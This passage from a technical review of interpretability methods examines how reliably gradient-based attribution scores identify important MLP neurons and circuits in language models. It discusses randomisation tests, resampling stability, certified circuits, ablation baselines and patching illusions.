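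The rise of 8.0 points is harder to interpret. If Balogh ranked neurons by the absolute size of their scores, the top 20 would include neurons that oppose the correct answer, and removing those neurons should raise the answer's probability. If he ranked them by signed scores, the top neurons should have supported the answer, and the rise would mean that the ranking clearly failed to predict the effect of ablating them together.

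Yu and Ananiadou, who ranked neurons without using gradients, found the opposite in Llama-7B, where zeroing ten neurons more than halved the correct answer's probability. This does not establish that the neurons store the fact either, but it shows that Balogh's finding does not hold for the top neurons on factual prompts in general.

Balogh found the routing structure only in the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, and he accepts earlier evidence that MLP blocks in middle layers promote correct facts. He argues that earlier components have already assembled most of the prediction by the last layer. A search of only that layer would therefore find few fact-storing neurons even if earlier layers contained many. He leaves open whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT store facts, since BERT reads text in both directions and works differently.

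In a separate test on 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of the other neurons in the last block, starting with the largest. The correct word reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. It did so for tightly constrained phrases, such as "300,000 km per second", but when the answer was Paris, the capital of France, it ranked 6,092nd. This supports his view that the last block alone does not retrieve most facts.

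The dispute is partly about what "storage" means, which ablation alone can't settle. It is easier to test the narrower claim that a neuron is specific to one fact. Researchers could suppress the neuron and check whether the probability of that fact falls much more than those of similar facts, just as Kniazev and Fijalkow compared two forced cells.

### Neurons for 46 cognitive tasks

In August 2026, Han and colleagues tested this kind of specificity for groups of tasks. They sorted their 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, because these draw on different networks in the human brain. They compared the 0.1 percent of neurons that attribution patching ranked highest for each task.

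The neuron lists for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 percent on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. For lists of equal length, 12.9 percent means that about 23 of every 100 neurons on one list are also on the other, and 3.0 percent means about 6. Random lists of this size would overlap by about 0.05 percent, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

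To test the sets, Han and colleagues patched one task's top neurons and measured accuracy on another task, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percent on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 percent when they were not.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
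| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The comparison across domains is a demanding control. Each set contains the same number of neurons, all ranked highly for some task, so the contrast cannot be due merely to top-ranked neurons mattering more than random ones. Results were similar with mean and zero ablation and with cut-offs from 0.05 to 5 percent. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where ablating the top neurons for one task had only a modest effect on the others.

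Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could make their top neurons overlap even if the model did no reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. They found a division in GPT-2 between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. This makes shared vocabulary a less likely explanation, although GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models and may represent word meanings less finely. They report reaching the same conclusion after further controls for prompt similarity.

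These results show that gradient rankings can select sets of neurons with specific effects, even in very large models, but the results don't identify which neurons in a set produce the effect.

### What each study verified

The five searches differ most in what they changed during the test and in what they compared it with.

| Case | Ranking method | What the test changed | Data for the test | Comparison |
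|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparison | Attribution patching | 12 neurons together | 400 separate examples | Random sets |
| Emotion | Activation times output weight along the direction | Top neurons in all layers together | Separate events | Ten random draws |
| Addition | Attribution patching | All neurons outside the top 1% | No separate prompts reported | No random set reported |
| Sudoku | Difference in average activation | One or two neurons | 1,000 held-out positions | A second forced cell |
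| Cognitive tasks | Attribution patching | Top 0.1% together | Other tasks | Neurons from other domains |

Only the Sudoku and addition studies verified the effect of individual neurons on the model's answer, and the addition study, which used path patching, did so only for direct effects. The number-comparison study tested individual links between neurons. The emotion and cognitive-task studies tested only sets of neurons.

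Separate test data matter most when the list is short and the examples are few, because overfitting is then more likely. Comparison with random neurons shows that the effect does not come simply from disturbing some number of neurons. This test is easy to pass because most neurons have little effect on any given prompt, and what a random set has to match is a separate question. The second forced cell and the neurons from other domains are more informative because they show that an effect is specific.

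The cases also differ in how much they needed gradients. The emotion and Sudoku studies could do without them because their neurons were so close to the target. The comparison neurons in Qwen are in layers 14 and 15 of 28, many layers before the answer, so a gradient is more useful there, but its approximation is also more open to doubt.

None of the three studies that used attribution patching reports how well its scores matched exact patching of the same neurons one at a time. Checking a short list this way would take little computation. The two top-20 lists in the number-comparison study contain 28 different neurons, so freezing each one separately on all 400 test examples would take 11,200 forward passes for each of the two cases. The results would show which of the 12 neurons on both lists matter on their own.

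## How rankings change with prompts, baselines and controls

A neuron ranking depends on the model and on the prompts, baseline, scoring formula and cut-off that researchers choose. If another reasonable choice would put different neurons at the top, the original ranking is weak evidence about how the model works. Researchers can test this by changing one thing at a time, starting with the model.

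### Replacing the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that score the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map of scores at each stage. A map that stays the same cannot explain anything the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95 percent, then compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks.

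Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. The outputs of these two methods hardly changed when the weights were randomized. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

A bird's outline remained visible in the IG and gradient times input maps after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. The rank correlation between absolute scores also showed that the maps were still similar to the originals, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the input remains visible.

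Later work partly confirmed and partly disputed these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the data. It reports experiments on images containing more than one object, with models trained to identify one of them. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test there, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised the version of the test that randomizes weights starting at the output layer. Sarpong and Commey regard passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can respond to the weights and still be uninformative.

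### A randomisation test for neuron scores

There does not seem to be a published weight-randomisation test of gradient scores for MLP neurons, although one may exist. The most direct version would keep the weights up to the scored neurons and randomise those after them. Each neuron's activation difference $\delta_i$ would stay the same, but its derivative would change from $g_i$ to $g_i'$.

The image results suggest comparing signed scores. Suppose that the activation differences and both sets of derivatives are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero. The signed scores $\delta_i g_i$ and $\delta_i g_i'$ then have zero correlation. For the absolute scores,

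$$\log|\delta_i g_i| = \log|\delta_i| + \log|g_i|.$$

The activation-difference term is the same before and after randomisation and contributes half of the variance, so the logarithms of the absolute scores before and after have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation would be higher if activation differences varied more between neurons than derivatives did. A ranking by absolute score could therefore look fairly stable even if the gradient had lost all information about the trained model.

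If the target is a projection read straight after the neuron's own block, there are no later weights to randomise. Researchers could instead replace the representation's direction with a random one of the same length. RelP and GIM would be especially worth testing because, like guided backpropagation, they modify the backward pass. But they still use the trained weights, so there is no strong reason to expect them to fail as guided backpropagation does.

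The closest experiment on language models tested descriptions of units rather than attribution scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions of them with randomised weights. A language model then used a description of each latent to pick out the text that activated it. It did about equally well for the trained and randomised models, and both results were far from those of a control that should perform at chance. Clear descriptions of top-ranked neurons are therefore not enough to show that the ranking has found something the model learned.

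### Drawing new prompts

Most resampling experiments score edges rather than neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) first measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts in GPT-2 Small. They patched every edge exactly on every prompt and divided the standard deviation of each edge's effect by the size of the mean effect. This ratio was often close to 0.5 for exact patching but often above 1 for attribution patching, so the gradient estimates added noise to effects that already varied.

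An average over enough prompts can be reliable even when the ratio is large. With 100 independent prompts, a ratio of 1 gives the average a standard error of 10 percent. This is accurate enough to separate an important edge from a negligible one, but not to order edges near a cut-off. If two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 0.95, independent errors of 10 percent would put them in the wrong order about 36 percent of the time.

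Méloux and colleagues then searched for circuits repeatedly in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used EAP-IG, which scores edges with IG along a path through the inputs. One set of runs used 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the prompts in the original dataset. Overlap is again the fraction of all edges in either circuit that appear in both. Circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

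| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. The rows are not fully comparable, because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement. A bootstrap sample also contains only about 63 percent of the distinct prompts on average, so it provides less information than a new dataset of the same size.

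Changing the scoring formula or the inserted values sometimes had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings for a task about years produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. But the circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. On the name-completion task, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that match the model so poorly does not show that several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

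*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the variation to how EAP-IG weights gradients. The method changes the input in equal steps and weights each step's gradient equally, although most of the change in an internal activation may happen in a few of those steps.

For example, let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1 along the input path. Suppose one activation equals $\alpha^3$ and adds 1.5 times its square to $m$, while another equals $\alpha$ and adds its square. Their true contributions are 1.5 and 1. EAP-IG reverses their order, giving the first a score of $\int_0^1 3\alpha^3\,d\alpha = 0.75$ and the second a score of 1. Conductance gives the correct values because it accounts for the first activation's uneven change along the path. IG along a straight path through the activations themselves would also give the correct values in this example.

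For each task, Wu and colleagues took four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. Circuits based on conductance overlapped between samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and were similarly faithful. Even with better weighting, circuits for individual prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small fell into two groups according to template, with almost no overlap between them. An average over both templates may therefore describe neither well. The earlier study may have found higher overlap after paraphrasing because its changes in wording were milder, or because it averaged scores over many prompts before comparing circuits.

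Rankings can also be stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched three times for a circuit that represents whether something is alive, with different random seeds and subsets of prompts. The resulting sets of edges overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but they would measure it over at least 100 bootstrap samples, a much stricter test than three runs.

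### A guarantee against small changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a formal guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat this many times. A component counts as part of the circuit if its probability of selection exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and as outside it if its probability of exclusion does. The method makes no decision about the remaining components. With high confidence, each decision it does make holds for any dataset that differs by at most

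$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples.

If someone changes $r$ examples, a run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, in which case the change doesn't affect that run. A component's selection probability can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ keeps a majority if $\tau-(1-p^r) \ge 0.5$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula. With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, the guarantee covers up to five changed examples. However, each run then uses only about a tenth of the data, so the method can certify only components it reliably selects from small samples.

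In GPT-2 Small, certified circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits at equal or higher accuracy. The experiments on individual neurons used image classifiers, where certified circuits had up to 41 percent fewer neurons and were up to 56 percent more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. The study did not test MLP neurons in language models, but the procedure could be applied to them because it accepts any selection method. The procedure would not catch an error that recurs in every subsample, such as a false negative caused by saturation. Replacing five prompts is also a much smaller change than switching to a new template.

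### Do the same neurons recur across examples but not tasks?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested MLP neurons directly in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion and three kinds of multiple-choice question. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10 percent of neurons by EAP-IG or RelP. The task's set included every neuron selected on at least half of the prompts. They repeated the procedure for attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

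They then zeroed each set and measured accuracy on 200 separate prompts. In the table, necessity is the accuracy lost from zeroing a task's set minus the loss from zeroing a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the loss from zeroing a task's own set minus the average loss from zeroing the other five tasks' sets. Reuse is the median proportion of a single prompt's selected units that belong to the task's set.

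| Measure | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 3.9% | 4.5% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Necessity | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Specificity gap | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |

The neuron sets were specific to their tasks, but most neurons selected on one prompt were selected on fewer than half of the others. Li and Subramani conclude that neurons are too fine-grained to characterise a task in general, while heads and blocks are too coarse to isolate what is specific to it.

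The low reuse, 3.9 percent, is compatible with a stable core of important neurons, though the experiment does not show that one exists. Ten percent of the 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B is about 24,000 neurons per prompt, and many of them probably have very small scores. If the same 200 neurons ranked highest on every prompt, they would make up less than 1 percent of each selection. The reuse is also far above chance, because if a random 10 percent of neurons were selected for each prompt, practically no neuron would appear on half of 1,000 prompts.

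Zeroing the neuron set for name completion did not lower accuracy. A related experiment on autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B may explain why. Zeroing the 256 latents that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100 percent, but zeroing each prompt's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani infer that the shared latents encode the sentence template and that those selecting the name differ between prompts. If neurons behave similarly, keeping only those that recur across prompts would remove the ones that matter most.

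RelP and EAP-IG also selected different neurons for the same task. Their sets had an average overlap of 0.16, yet both were necessary and specific on average, so more than one set can pass these tests. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up rather than the formulas, because RelP took its derivative at the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averaged derivatives along the path between the two prompts.

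### Would random neurons look influential too?

Researchers who rank neurons by activation difference times gradient and patch the top ones often see a large effect. One objection is that sorting would find influential neurons even among random ones, because any list of hundreds of thousands of numbers contains extreme values.

A calculation shows how serious this objection is. It gives each neuron in Gemma-2-2B a random activation difference and a random derivative, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and assumes that the gradient estimates are exact and the effects add up. Patching the 100 neurons with the largest positive products then changes $m$ by about 680, while patching 100 random neurons typically changes it by about 10 in either direction. The top neurons therefore have nearly 70 times the effect of random ones, even though the model has no meaningful structure.

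To have a large product, a neuron must behave differently on the two prompts as well as have a large gradient. This advantage over the gradient alone does not answer the objection, because the product has it in the random model too. There, the top 100 neurons chosen by derivative alone would typically change $m$ by only about 38, and in an unpredictable direction.

The ranking favours neurons with large activation differences, which may have high peaks simply because their activations vary a lot. So even if top-ranked neurons have sharper activation peaks on particular tokens than random ones, this may not mean that they are easier to interpret.

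The most direct test is to fix the list of neurons, then patch them on prompt pairs that were not used in the ranking. In the random model, the new pairs would have new activation differences, and the average effect would be zero. A consistent effect in the right direction would show that the neurons respond to something the prompts share.

A narrower test would compare the top neurons with random neurons from the same layers that have similar activation sizes and similar differences between prompts. If the random neurons had nearly as much effect, the gradient would have added little to the selection. This control would not be enough on its own, because the gradient also helps to pick influential neurons in the random model. Repeating the comparison on new prompts would be more informative, and would also show whether the matched neurons have similarly sharp peaks.

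Patching the neurons during an unrelated task tests whether they are specific to the task being studied. Neurons that help the model produce any fluent answer could pass both other tests, but patching them would also damage performance on the unrelated task. The unrelated task should be one the model normally does well, since accuracy near chance cannot fall much.

Li and Subramani come close to this combination, using separate prompts, other tasks and random sets of equal size. Sorting random numbers is unlikely to produce the specificity gaps they report. But their random neuron sets match the selected sets in size and not in activations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradient contributed.

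Comparing the top of a ranking with its lower parts is a less decisive test. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, removing the top-20 circuit reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06 in four models, while removing the best comparison set from another band of the ranking left it between 0.58 and 0.74. This supports the ranking's order, but the top band would also have a larger effect than lower bands in the random model.

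### Choices inside exact patching

Exact patching gives the true effect of one intervention, but researchers still choose the intervention and how to measure its effect. In 2024, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared several common choices and found that they could lead to different conclusions about which components matter. They recommended replacing words in the prompt rather than adding random noise to the token embeddings, because noise can produce activations that the model would not normally encounter. To measure the effect, they generally preferred the logit difference to the probability of the correct answer.

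Measuring effects by probability can hide components that oppose the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 1 percent in the corrupted run. A patch that raises its logit by 2 increases the probability by 5.9 percentage points, but a patch that lowers the logit by 2 reduces it by only 0.9 points. The second patch would rank far below the first by change in probability, although the two are equally strong on the logit scale.

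When Méloux and colleagues varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 Small, the set of important edges changed. The overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. A ranking based on one noise level may therefore not hold at another.

Rankings can also depend on whether clean values are inserted into a corrupted run or corrupted values into a clean run, for example when neurons are redundant. Researchers who report agreement with exact patching need to say which direction they used, because agreement in one direction does not guarantee agreement in the other.

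The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking even when every estimate is exact. Consider two neurons whose derivatives are always 1:

| Neuron | Current activation | Dataset mean | Source activation | Effect of zero ablation | Effect of mean ablation | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 3.8 | 4 | −4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −2 |

Neuron D matters more than neuron E under zero ablation, because zero is far from D's usual value, but E matters more under the other two interventions. Both rankings are correct, but only patching isolates the difference between the two prompts.

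Li and Subramani repeated their tests with mean ablation, using averages over the corrupted prompts. Across task pairs, the accuracy losses from mean and zero ablation correlated at 0.86 for EAP-IG neuron sets and 0.80 for RelP sets. The average specificity gaps grew to 36.1 and 30.7 points, respectively. Among the largest differences, the necessity of the RelP sets fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. The main conclusions about the sets hold under both kinds of ablation, but these results do not show that a different baseline would select the same neurons, because the neurons came from the original rankings.

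Faithfulness can also be misleading on single prompts because its denominator, the change in the full model's score between the corrupted and clean prompts, can be very small. If that change is 0.02 and the circuit's score changes by 0.06, faithfulness is 3 although the absolute difference is only 0.04. Wu and colleagues attribute extremely poor scores on individual prompts mainly to this problem rather than to defects in the circuits.

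### Patching a direction the model does not use

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching along a direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Patching whole activations avoids this risk. For example, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be perpendicular unit directions in the space of an MLP block's neuron activations. Suppose the source and destination runs differ by $\Delta$ along $d_1$, which has no effect on the block's output. The runs have the same value along $d_2$, although moving along $d_2$ would affect the output.

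Now suppose that a researcher patches along the mixed direction $v = (d_1+d_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the runs along $v$ is $\Delta/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(d_1+d_2\right).$$

Patching $v$ moves the activations along $d_2$ and changes the output. Patching $d_1$ or $d_2$ alone would not change the output, because $d_1$ does not affect later layers and the runs do not differ along $d_2$. A researcher could conclude from the result for $v$ that the model uses $v$ to carry the information. Directions like $d_1$ exist because changes in several neurons can cancel exactly in the block's output.

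If researchers start from such a direction and search for neurons that read it, they will find neurons that respond to the artificial movement along $d_2$. Exact patching would confirm these neurons' effects, even though they play no such role in ordinary runs. Patching one neuron at a time can mislead in a similar way if another neuron's change normally cancels the change in the patched neuron.

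Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations could meet it. They also attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions. The first argument is about when to call a result an illusion and does not change the algebra above.

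Researchers can test a direction in an MLP block without settling that argument. They remove the part of $v$ that cannot affect the block's output and patch along what remains. In the example, only $d_2$ remains, and the effect disappears because the runs have the same value along it. If the effect survives in another case, this explanation does not apply there. The test is harder to apply in the residual stream, where the number-comparison study trained one of its two directions, because there is usually no direction that every later block ignores exactly.
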